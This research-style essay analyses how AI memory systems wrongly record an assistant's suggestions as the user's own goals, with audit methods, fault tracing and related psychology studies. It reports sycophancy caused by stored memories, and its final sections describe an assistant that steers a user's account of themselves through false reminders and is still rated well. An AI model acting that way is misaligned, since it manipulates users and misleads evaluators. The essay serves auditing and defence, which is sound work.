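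Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty of this subset. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

where $p$ is the flagged rate among $n$ records, $\theta$ is the corrected rate, $q_1$ is sensitivity and $q_0$ is specificity. The hand-labelled subset contains $m_1$ misattributed and $m_0$ sound records. When misattributions are rare, the term for specificity matters most, so most of the labelling should go into sound records. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the result to decide how many more of each to label.

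If the judge above checks 1,000 records and 100 of each kind are labelled by hand, their method gives an interval from 0% to about 28%. Labelling 200 random records by hand, without the judge, would give about 7% to 16%. A judge this weak doesn't help estimate the rate, though it can still help find examples.

Model judges are more accurate on some tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then ran a bootstrap that drew whole papers at random, varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity to account for the small number of labelled pairs, and applied the correction each time. A memory audit can use the same method, drawing users instead of papers.

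Measuring the judge once and reusing the numbers for every extractor can give wrong results. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, sharing the numbers between models made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

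An auditor who compares two extractors therefore needs a hand-labelled subset for each. The auditor should also be careful about using a judge's scores on scripted conversations to correct a misattribution rate from real ones, since the errors may be easier to spot in a script.

### Mistakes that spoil an audit

A judge or annotator needs to see both speakers' turns, with speaker labels. Someone who sees only the user's messages can't tell whether a recorded view came from the assistant or was fabricated, and may reject a record of a suggestion the user adopted.

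An audit has to trace each memory back to something the user typed, because earlier records aren't evidence of what the user said. In Dash and colleagues' data, adding memories from past conversations raised the word overlap from 70% to 84%, but any misattribution in those memories would have counted as support.

Treating "sounds good" as adoption understates both error rates. Of the 1,000 unadopted suggestions from the beginning of this section, 50 became wrong records. If users replied "sounds good" to 200 of the suggestions, and 30 of those became records, an annotator who counts all 200 as adopted will find only 20 wrong records among 800 unadopted suggestions. The per-suggestion rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, and the per-record rate from 12.5% to 5%.

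A judge prompt borrowed from another benchmark can miss misattribution. In *MemFail*, Garg and colleagues check whether a fact is in the memory using a judge that accepts any trace of it, even one attached to the wrong person. This is reasonable there because a separate step checks for lost details. In a misattribution audit, that judge would give the same result for "The assistant suggested teacher training" and "User wants to become a teacher".

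## How to trace a wrong record to its cause and follow its effects on later answers

An audit can show that "User wants to become a teacher" is a misattribution without showing why the system wrote it. The extractor may have received the transcript without speaker labels, or it may have written an accurate record that a later update exaggerated. Both faults leave the same sentence in memory but need different repairs, so it helps to find out first which step introduced the error.

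### Finding the step that went wrong

*MemTrace* adds statements to a memory system's code that record each run as a graph of variables and operations. A variable is a piece of data, such as a message, a record or a prompt. An operation is a step, such as extraction or search, that turns some variables into others. The links between them show which text went into which step, so an auditor can follow a stored sentence back to its source message even if hundreds of turns lie in between.

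Given a wrong answer, the method looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation:

$$o^* = \underset{o \in D}{\arg\min}\; t_o$$

Here $t_o$ is the time when operation $o$ ran. An operation belongs to the set $D$ if its output was wrong, everything it depended on had worked, and correcting its output would have led to the right answer, assuming every later step worked. The last condition is a thought experiment, because rerunning a long history for every suspected operation would take too much computation.

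*MemTrace* assigns each failure of the memory system to one of five steps. The right-hand column of the table adapts its definitions to misattribution.

| Step | Definition in *MemTrace* | Equivalent for the teacher transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The needed information never enters the memory | The first version of the record already says "wants to become a teacher" |
| Update | An update removes or degrades the information | "User asked how long teacher training takes" becomes "User wants to become a teacher" |
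| Deletion | The system removes a record that contains the information | The system deletes "User means to stay in accounting" |
| Retrieval | The information is in memory, but the search doesn't return it | The search returns an old record about teaching but misses "User decided against teaching" |
| Answering | The model has the information but still answers wrongly | The record says that the assistant suggested teaching, but the answer mentions "your plan to teach" |

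The original definitions all describe information that the system lost or failed to use. A misattribution adds false information, so an audit needs a separate label for it. The published tests also left out questions that the conversation doesn't answer. In the teacher transcript, "What does the user want to do next?" would be such a question, because the user never said.

To test the method, five of the researchers labelled 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the graph from the original messages and correctly identified the type of error in 70% of Mem0's failures and the exact operation in 59%. When the same model read the log all at once, it scored 35% and 5%, partly because the log was so long that the researchers had to cut off its beginning. Across all four systems, the agent that followed the graph scored 54% and 38%, so its results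 are leads for a person to check. People also find the task hard, and pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of cases in the first round of labelling.

Finding the faulty step is still worthwhile. When a model rewrote only the prompts used in the step that *MemTrace* had identified, Mem0's score on questions about long conversations rose from 59% to 67%. When the model rewrote all three of Mem0's prompts together, without knowing which step had failed, the score fell to 45%.

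An auditor who has the wrong record can work backwards to the earliest version that overstates what the user said. If the first version uses "wants", the fault is in extraction. If the first version uses "asked about" and a later one changes it to "wants", the fault is in an update. If no version overstates anything and the assistant still talks about "your plan to teach", the fault is in retrieval or answering.

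### Testing the possible causes

Once the auditor knows which step introduced the error, they can look for the cause by changing one thing at that step and keeping the transcript, the model and the rest of the prompt the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing speaker labels | Labels intact, removed or swapped | Misattributions rise when the labels are missing or wrong |
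| Records that can only be about the user | Whether a record may begin with "The assistant" | Misattributions fall when it may |
| Short assent read as commitment | The user's reply: silence, "okay" or a refusal | "Okay" produces more misattributions than silence does |
| Lost hedges | The strength of the user's wording and the length limit for records | "I might" and "I will" lead to the same record |
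| Repeated rewriting | The number of updates after an accurate first record | The wording gets stronger as updates accumulate |

The most direct evidence concerns speaker labels. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) relabelled every message in a set of test conversations as the user's before passing them to Mem0, so that the extractor would take in the assistant's objections to what the user had said. Mem0 did record the objections, but typically as the user's own beliefs. In one conversation, a user argued that a man should break up with his girlfriend by text. Ordinary Mem0 recorded that view. With the labels changed, it recorded that the user preferred a text but "also believes breakups should be in person".

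Bensal and colleagues give examples of this but no count. They also replaced the labels with wrong ones, which may do more harm than removing them, since an extractor without labels can sometimes work out the speaker from the content. The quickest check is to log the exact text the extractor receives. This check is especially important for extractors that rely on the labels to decide what to ignore. According to an error report that GPT-5.4 compiled from *MemTrace*'s results, the open-source version of Mem0 instructs its extractor to store only facts from the user's messages. If an assistant's suggestion is labeled as the user's, that instruction no longer keeps it out.

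The evidence about record formats is weaker. Among the records that Bensal and colleagues print, nearly all of Mem0's begin with "User". Zep, another memory product, can also make the assistant the subject, as in "Assistant suggests saying a brief goodbye to the host". However, Zep stored the same advice a second time as "A brief goodbye should be said to the host", which names no speaker. So allowing records to mention the assistant doesn't guarantee that every copy of its advice will. The two products differ in many other ways, so a fair test would use one extractor with two output formats and count how often records about the assistant replace the misattributed ones and how often they are only added alongside them.

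A system can record a user's assent as stronger than it was. In a conversation about pain, the assistant corrected a user's explanation, and the user said this made sense and added, "I suppose the pressure could lead to tissue damage". Mem0 recorded that the user "now understands" this. The user did more than say "okay", but "I suppose" is a weak basis for "understands". A test of whether an assent caused a wrong record should include cases where the user ignored the suggestion, because the extractors in Zhan and colleagues' study stored 13% of suggestions as the user's choice even though the user had ignored them. If "User wants to become a teacher" appears as often when the user ignores the suggestion as when they say "okay", the assent didn't cause it. The assent also can't be the cause if the system wrote the record before the user replied.

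A memory system can drop a hedge even when the record has plenty of room for it. One user conceded that involving teenagers in setting boundaries "can be beneficial", but then insisted that parents should decide. Mem0 recorded the concession as a belief that involving teenagers "is beneficial".

Bensal and colleagues found a reason to doubt that compression causes this. They replaced the extracted records with summaries of different lengths, and length made no consistent difference to how often a model adopted the user's mistaken view. The extractor's choice of text may matter more than the amount it keeps. But their experiment measured later answers, not the wording of records, so a test of how records handle hedges should still vary the length limit.

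Rewriting an accurate record can damage it. The error report on Mem0 describes a record that someone had a new tennis racket from a sports store. An update turned it into a statement about improving their game with a new racket and dropped the store. Another update merged two visits to car shows into one. An update that drops where a racket came from could just as easily drop who first mentioned teaching. The error report may itself contain mistakes, since it is a model's summary of an imperfect method's findings.

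Rewriting can also remove errors. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted false statements in two types of memory. The errors gradually faded from a memory that the system rewrote after every turn, but stayed in one that kept each exchange as a separate entry. Scripted conversations that test rewrites can show which of the two happens in a given system, as long as the first record is accurate.

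Causes can also combine. A format that allows only records about the user may do little harm while the speaker labels are intact, because the extractor can leave the suggestion out. Testing all four combinations of labels and format would reveal the combined effect, but changing one at a time might not.

### Can a model recognise its own words?

Even with correct labels, a model might lose track of what came from whom. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a task from psychology. Reality monitoring is a person's ability to tell something they perceived from something they imagined. In the version for language models, each trial uses a pair of related words. The model either receives both words and copies the second, or receives only the first and generates the second. Later, it has to say whether the second word was given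 to it or generated by it.

The researchers tested six open models (four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models). In the first experiment, they asked about the source within the same trial. The models identified their own words correctly every time. Their accuracy on outside words varied, falling to 48% for one small model in one version of the task. Many of those mistakes began earlier, when a model wrote a different word from the one it had been given to copy.

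In the second experiment, the models completed a whole block of word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the outside words but only 38% of their own, attributing the other 62% to someone else. An assistant that made this mistake with its suggestions would often treat its own ideas as the user's.

The figures look less like confusion about particular words once both are read together. The models said "outside" for 76% of the outside words and for 62% of their own, so they mostly leaned towards one answer. A standard measure separates this leaning from real discrimination:

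$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of its own words that a model correctly identifies as its own, $F$ is the share of outside words that it wrongly identifies as its own, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A model that can't tell the two apart scores 0, whichever answer it gives more often. Most of the models scored close to 0 without feedback, but Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 in the shorter test and 1.6 in the longer one. One version of Gemma attributed all its own words to an outside source in 376 of 400 runs.

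Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both averages to about 57%, raising the average for their own words and lowering it for outside ones. One Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. After the delay, the models' stated confidence barely predicted whether an answer was correct. An auditor should therefore be wary of filtering records by asking an extractor how sure it is that the user said something.

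However, word pairs are weak evidence about how models attribute goals in real chats. A single word doesn't show who is speaking, while "You could train as a teacher" and "I want to teach" differ in pronoun and verb. The models also had to copy the outside words into their output, so the two kinds of word differed only in whether they had also appeared in the prompt. In a chat, a suggestion often appears only in the assistant's turn. An extractor may also read a labelled transcript in a separate step, which is closer to looking something up than to remembering it. Ranjan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to richer material, and the models they tested are small or old by late 2026 standards.

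The larger problem is that the task tests only whether a model can identify who raised an idea. A model could correctly identify itself as the one that suggested teaching and still record that the user wants to teach, because it misread the user's reply. A closer test would give an extractor real suggestions and ask separately who first raised each idea and what the memory should record about the user. If the extractor correctly names the assistant but still writes "User wants to become a teacher", it has misjudged whether the user accepted the suggestion, and better speaker labels are unlikely to help.

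### How people keep records of conversations

People who take notes on a conversation also lose track of what prompted an answer, even when they know who was speaking. *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) checked the notes investigators took during 20 interviews with children who may have been abused against audiotapes of the interviews. The notes were supposed to be verbatim, but they left out 57% of the interviewers' utterances and 25% of the relevant details the children gave.

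The notes also misrepresented how the details came up. Lamb and colleagues sorted the interviewers' utterances by how much they steered the child, from open invitations to suggestive questions. The notes linked only 44% of the children's details to the right type of utterance, and the mistakes tended to make the questions look more open than they were. For example, if a child says "yes" to "Was the car red?", the notes might imply that the child mentioned a red car when asked what happened.

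Something similar happens in a chat memory if a user answers "yes, maybe" to "Would you enjoy teaching?" and the answer is recorded as "User would enjoy teaching". The record identifies the right speaker but omits the question, so the answer looks spontaneous. The comparison is limited because the investigators wrote by hand while interviewing, whereas an extractor has the whole transcript. Still, it suggests checking whether the record includes the question the user was answering, because an audit of speakers alone would miss the omission.

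In *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999), mothers interviewed their four-year-olds about a play session that the mothers hadn't seen. The researchers told half of the mothers beforehand to try to remember both the meaning and the exact words, then tested all the mothers' memory about three days later. An auditor could borrow this design by running two copies of an extractor on the same transcripts and telling only one to keep track of who said what and in which words. If both make equally many misattributions, the instruction isn't enough and the team has to change something else.

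### Following an error through later turns

A false statement by the assistant can affect the rest of a conversation in two ways. Suppose the assistant says, "Since you want to become a teacher, you should apply by March." The memory may store the supposed wish and supply it for later answers. The user may also reply, "What do I need for the application?", which keeps the conversation on teaching whether or not the wish was stored.

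Xiao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, with errors about preferences, plans, decisions, routines, constraints and personal details. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's answer with either a correct or an erroneous version that differed in a single claim. One version went to the memory and one to the model that played the user and wrote the next question. That gave four combinations, which they followed for 12 more turns. The effects are differences between averages:

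$$\text{total effect} = \bar{Y}_{ee} - \bar{Y}_{cc}$$

$$\text{memory effect} = \bar{Y}_{ec} - \bar{Y}_{cc}$$

$$\text{question effect} = \bar{Y}_{ce} - \bar{Y}_{cc}$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the share of conversations that show the error at a given turn. The first letter indicates whether the memory received the correct (c) or erroneous (e) answer, and the second indicates which one the simulated user saw.

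The researchers looked for the error in the memory, in the assistant's normal answers, and in its answers to a direct question about the fact. They also checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, which can reveal an influence that doesn't show in the text.

In ordinary answers, the error faded quickly. Two small open models gave the answers, and one turn after the error, the total effect was 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. After 12 turns, the effects were 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory and in answers to direct questions, and most of that lasting effect came through the memory. An auditor who reads only ordinary answers could therefore conclude that a wrong record no longer matters, even though one direct question would make the error reappear.

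Errors about preferences lasted longest with Qwen, while errors about plans lasted longest with OLMo, where they also changed what the simulated user asked next. A record like "User wants to become a teacher" could count as either a preference or a plan.

The researchers then tried repairing some of the conversations shortly after the error. The table shows how much more often answers to direct questions contained the error than they did in an untouched conversation, averaged over the following turns.

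| Repair | Remaining effect, in percentage points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

Restoring the memory removed most of the error, but some of it remained in the conversation that was still open. The same could happen if a user deletes the teacher record midway through a chat, after the assistant has mentioned the user's "plan".

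Xiao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the false claim had been stored in memory, 125 for one model and 120 for the other, so their figures don't show how often an assistant's statement ends up there. A model also played the user, and a real person might object to a false claim about their own plans. The main pattern doesn't seem to depend on the judge. When a second model re-evaluated all the outcomes, it found fewer errors overall, but the memory route still had the stronger effect.

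An audit can use a simpler version of this design, with two copies of the same memory, one containing "User wants to become a teacher" and the other "User asked how long teacher training takes". The auditor asks the assistant the same questions with each copy, some about careers and some about holidays or money, to see where the wrong record changes the answers.

### How stored views change answers

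Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer measured how strongly such records can influence an answer. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of being right, using 398 multiple-choice questions from science and medicine and 200 two-option moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a mistaken view that would lead to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which a user defended that view and an assistant gently corrected it.

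The tested model then answered the question under five conditions: with no earlier conversation, with the full conversation, or with the records that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from it. The main measure counts only the questions that the model had answered correctly without any context:

$$\text{sycophancy} = \frac{\text{correct answers that changed to the user's mistaken option}}{\text{all answers that were correct without context}}$$

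On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistaken view 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation, compared with 41.2% when given Mem0's records, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 records, about 47 tokens in total. The share of correct answers fell from 95% without context to 56% with Mem0, and guessing would give 50%.

All five models in the study showed the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2 rose from 1.1% to 3.5% with Mem0.

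Some of the moral results may reflect deference more than error. In the published example, a boy can stand up to a bully or run away, and running away counts as the wrong answer. The question is "What should the user do?", which gives the model a reason to consider what the user believes. A model that has read that the user prefers to avoid confrontation could reasonably choose running away. The science questions don't have this problem, and the increase on those was only a few percentage points.

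The researchers also varied the conversations. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 adopted the mistaken moral view, in percent. These figures differ slightly from the ones above because they are averages of three runs rather than five.

| User | Assistant | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the mistaken view | Corrects gently | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Keeps the mistaken view | Agrees | 15.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 24.8 |
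| Keeps the mistaken view | Challenges firmly | 5.3 | 42.1 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| Retracts it | Challenges firmly | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

With Mem0, whether the assistant agreed or objected made almost no difference, which fits an extractor that stores only what the user says. A retraction by the user made a large difference with every product. This helps users who notice a mistake and say so, but someone who never adopted a suggestion has nothing to retract and may not realise that anything needs correcting.

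Bensal and colleagues tested the effects of the records' content and their presentation in the prompt separately. Averaged over the three products, GPT-5.2 adopted the mistaken moral view in 31.2% of cases when the records appeared in a list headed "Available memories", and in 20.0% when the same records appeared as part of a chat. When the model received the full conversation instead, the rate was 21.4% in the memory list and 12.6% with minimal instructions. Both what is selected and how it is presented contribute, so an auditor who traces a bad answer to a record should also test how the record's presentation affects the answer.

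They then tried three changes to Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that the memories might reflect opinions or misconceptions. The second relabelled every message as the user's, so that the extractor would include the assistant's turns. The third replaced extraction with short summaries that kept both speakers' contributions. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is accuracy on a separate recall test.

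| Version of Mem0 | Mistaken moral view adopted | Mistaken science view adopted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0 | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Warning in the prompt | 26.5 | 2.4 | 72.6 |
| Assistant's turns included, labelled as the user's | 20.3 | 2.2 | 75.2 |
| Summaries of both speakers | 12.8 | 1.3 | 75.7 |

Relabelling halved sycophancy on the moral questions and slightly improved recall, but it also filled the memory with the assistant's opinions under the user's name. A team that judged its memory only by the quality of later answers would count relabelling as a success. Bensal and colleagues describe it as a probe and advise against deploying it. They consider an extractor that records both views and who expressed each one more promising. They don't recommend the summaries as a replacement either, because their version can't reconcile new information with old and would probably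 get worse as the history grows.

The stored beliefs in the main experiments were the user's, so applying the results to misattributed records is an inference. Part of that inference is safe, because an answering model that sees only the sentence "User believes it's best to avoid confrontation" can't base its answer on who said this first. The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers chose beliefs that contradicted the correct answer, whereas an assistant's own suggestions will usually be consistent with the answers the model would give anyway. A misattributed record may therefore seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one. It is more likely to make the assistant repeat its earlier advice with greater confidence, which a test that counts only wrong answers wouldn't detect.

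## What a wrong record can do to the user's account of themselves

When a wrong record leads an assistant to repeat its own advice, the user has to respond to it again, this time as something they supposedly want. If they go along with it, their reply can look like confirmation of the record. In the teacher transcript, this sequence would take five steps.

| Step | Teacher transcript | What researchers have tested |
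|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The assistant suggests training as a teacher, and the user asks how long it takes. | Assistants make many suggestions that users don't follow, as Karnam and colleagues found. |
| Record | "User wants to become a teacher" | Extractors stored 13% of ignored suggestions as the user's choice in Zhan and colleagues' tests, which didn't include suggestions the user asked about. |
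| Reminder | "Since you want to become a teacher, would evening courses suit you?" | Stored beliefs change later answers, as Bensal and colleagues found. How often assistants repeat a wrong goal to the user is unknown. |
| Assent | "Yes, evenings would be better." | This is conjecture for chat memory, although experiments with false feedback test something similar. |
| New record | "User prefers evening courses for their teacher training" | Zhan and colleagues' extractors stored 95% of the choices that users stated themselves. An assent to a reminder may give a different result. |

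The sequence as a whole is untested, but it could happen without anyone lying. The assistant's prompt contains a goal but doesn't show that the assistant first suggested it. The user answers a practical question, which is easier than disputing its premise. The extractor then stores a preference for evenings, which the user did express. An auditor who read only the last exchange would find the new record well supported.

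The user's "yes" may only be about which evenings they have free. Or they may have forgotten who first mentioned teaching and assume it was them, or the reminder may have made them keener on teaching. Psychologists have studied similar reactions in other settings, mostly long before chatbots had memory.

### Accepting a false account of one's own choice

The closest experiments study choice blindness, the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs each participant saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

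Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% by any measure, including an interview afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Most went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons mentioned features that only the wrong face had, while others still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the wrong face looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed and confident as the rest.

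The trick also works with political opinions, not just with a preference between two strangers' faces, which is easy to lose track of. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the opinions themselves changed. In the first of two experiments, 140 people used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of each person's answers, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the people only had to read their answers out, and the other half also had to explain them. Everyone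 could change an answer that looked wrong. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The second experiment repeated this with 232 people.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. The table combines both experiments and shows how many points later ratings had moved towards the false answer on the 100-point scale. The figures are sums of the published model estimates.

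| Altered answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, after reading it out | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, after also explaining it | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted, after reading it out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted, after also explaining it | 30.3 | 20.2 |

After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the wrong side of the scale. For answers that the software hadn't altered, the figures were 12% and 17%.

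The table overstates the trick's effect. Participants were more likely to correct answers they felt sure about, so the accepted ones include more loosely held opinions. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem, because the software selected answers to alter at random. In that comparison, the shift was 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 after a week.

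The effect of explaining an answer is uncertain for the same reason. Participants who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, so the ones they accepted may have reflected especially weak opinions. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, which wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. If an assistant asks "What draws you to teaching?", the user might therefore object to the premise, or they might look for reasons, which could make the goal feel more like their own.

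*Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave US voters false feedback on their survey answers, offers the explanation that people look at what they have apparently said and work out why they must have said it. A memory record could prompt the same reasoning because it looks like a note of something the user once told the assistant.

The Swedish figures may not apply directly to chat memory. Participants in those studies had stated an opinion that the software then reversed, while the user in the teacher transcript had stated no opinion about teaching. This could make a false reminder easier to accept, since people with weak opinions corrected fewer answers. But people probably think harder about a career than about a survey question, and they may trust a chatbot's memory less than a tablet that has just recorded their answer.

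### Forgetting who had the idea

A user would be more likely to object to the reminder if they remembered that the assistant had brought up teaching. Whether they remember depends on source monitoring, which is how people work out where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed that people infer the source from the memory's features, such as sights and sounds, time and place, and traces of the effort of thinking something up. If these are too vague, people rely on cues such as how familiar the idea feels. In a chat, the assistant's ideas and the user's both appear as typed text on the same screen, which leaves fewer features to tell them apart.

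In their review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), Gingerich and Sullivan consider this the most plausible explanation of unconscious plagiarism, in which a person unknowingly presents someone else's idea as their own. Brown and Murphy's 1989 experiments established the usual way to study it. Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category and later tried to recall only their own. The Marginalian (2014) quotes a summary in which 75% of participants claimed at least one of someone else's examples. But such errors made up only 3% to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

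Even that may be too high. Participants had to list as many examples as they had originally given, so some of the errors were probably guesses. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by letting people leave gaps. But *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) found substantially more plagiarism when people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. The task was different, so the computer may not be the reason, but sharing a task with a machine didn't prevent the error.

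Developing someone else's idea makes people much more likely to claim it as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students suggest unusual uses for objects such as bricks and shoes. The students then wrote down improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. Out of 12 ideas from other people in each category, they claimed an average of 0.3 they had done nothing with, 0.5 they had imagined, and about 1.4 they had improved.

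The effect was the same whether participants had improved an idea for themselves or for an older adult, so Perfect and Stark rule out personal relevance as the cause. They had previously argued that improving an idea leaves traces similar to those of having it. Only 27 students completed this experiment, but a second one, about ideas for improving student life, produced the same pattern. In Perfect and Stark's earlier studies, the effect grew with time and persisted even when participants could earn money by avoiding the error.

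A user who compares teaching courses or rewrites a draft application is also developing the assistant's idea. They may have accepted the idea only for that task, yet later remember coming up with it themselves.

People also mistakenly credit their own ideas to others. When Hollins and colleagues asked participants to recall a partner's ideas, participants often included their own. These errors made up a larger share of their answers than the reverse error did when they tried to recall their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants gave away more ideas than they took, except among ideas they had improved, where they took more than they gave away. So people don't generally tend to claim every idea, but working on one seems to make them more likely to claim it.

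In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 participants each came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether they had come up with each underlying idea alone or with AI support.

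| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

When participants had written their own sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. They seem to have judged many ideas by who had written the sentence. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 in this condition, and the more confident answers were, if anything, slightly more often wrong.

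A user who discusses the assistant's suggestion in their own words is in much the same position as these participants. But the participants had asked the chatbot for the ideas and pasted them in, and the ideas had nothing to do with their own lives. People may remember better who first suggested something as personal as a change of career. Participants could rate themselves unsure but still had to pick one of two sources, so some wrong answers will have been guesses.

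People can also believe an idea was theirs without wanting to act on it. Someone who wrongly remembers inventing a recycling scheme may have no wish to run one. Similarly, a user could forget that the assistant brought up teaching and still know that they don't want to teach. Poor source memory makes a false reminder harder to challenge, but it isn't enough to create a goal. An auditor also has to check the transcript to establish where an idea came from, because asking the user isn't reliable.

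### What a "yes" is worth after a reminder

A self-report is good evidence of a goal if people who hold the goal are much more likely to report it than people who don't. A reminder can narrow this difference by making it easier for everyone to say yes. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a memory contains "User wants to become a teacher" for each of 100 people, and 30 of them really hold this goal. If $G$ means that a person holds the goal, then the probability of $G$ after a "yes" is

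$$P(G \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{yes} \mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } G)\,(1 - P(G))}$$

First, an auditor asks a neutral question, such as "Do you want to become a teacher, or not?" Suppose that 80% of the people who hold the goal say yes, and so do 20% of those who don't:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

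Now suppose the assistant says "Since you want to become a teacher" before it asks whether this is still the plan. With that reminder, 90% of the people who hold the goal say yes, but so do 60% of the others:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

A yes to the neutral question raises the probability that the person holds the goal from 0.30 to 0.63, while a yes to the reminder raises it only to 0.39. Yet more people say yes to the reminder. Out of 100 people, 69 agree, compared with 38 for the neutral question, but only 27 of the 69 hold the goal. A team that used agreement to check the assistant's memory would think the records had become more accurate.

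In this example, a "no" lowers the probability to just under 10% with either wording, because the reminder halves the share of noes both among people who hold the goal and among those who don't.

Counting related answers as if they were independent makes the problem worse. Suppose a user says yes after the reminder and, a week later, says yes to the neutral question as well. An auditor who treats the two answers as independent would start from 0.39 and update with the neutral question's 80% and 20%, which gives 0.72. But the second answer may depend on the first. The user may want to be consistent, or may now remember teaching as their own plan. The correct calculation, in odds, takes this into account:

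$$\frac{P(G \mid y_1, y_2)}{P(\text{not } G \mid y_1, y_2)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(y_1 \mid G)}{P(y_1 \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(y_2 \mid y_1, G)}{P(y_2 \mid y_1, \text{not } G)}$$

Here $y_1$ is the first "yes" and $y_2$ is the second. If everyone who agreed after the reminder repeats their answer, the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 0.39. If 95% of those who hold the goal and 70% of those who don't repeat their "yes", the probability rises to 0.47. Both values are far below 0.72.

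A memory makes this mistake easy because each answer can leave its own record. The teacher record, the preference for evening courses and the survey answer could all come from one suggestion by the assistant, even though they look like three separate pieces of evidence.

### Judging whether an assistant serves or influences its user

An evaluator who wants to know whether an assistant is good for its users might ask them whether it helps them pursue their plans. The user in the teacher transcript could truthfully say yes, because the assistant found them a suitable evening course. But they would give the same answer whether the plan was theirs to begin with or came from a wrong record and a few reminders. In the second case, the assistant would earn a good rating for helping with a plan it had led the user to adopt.

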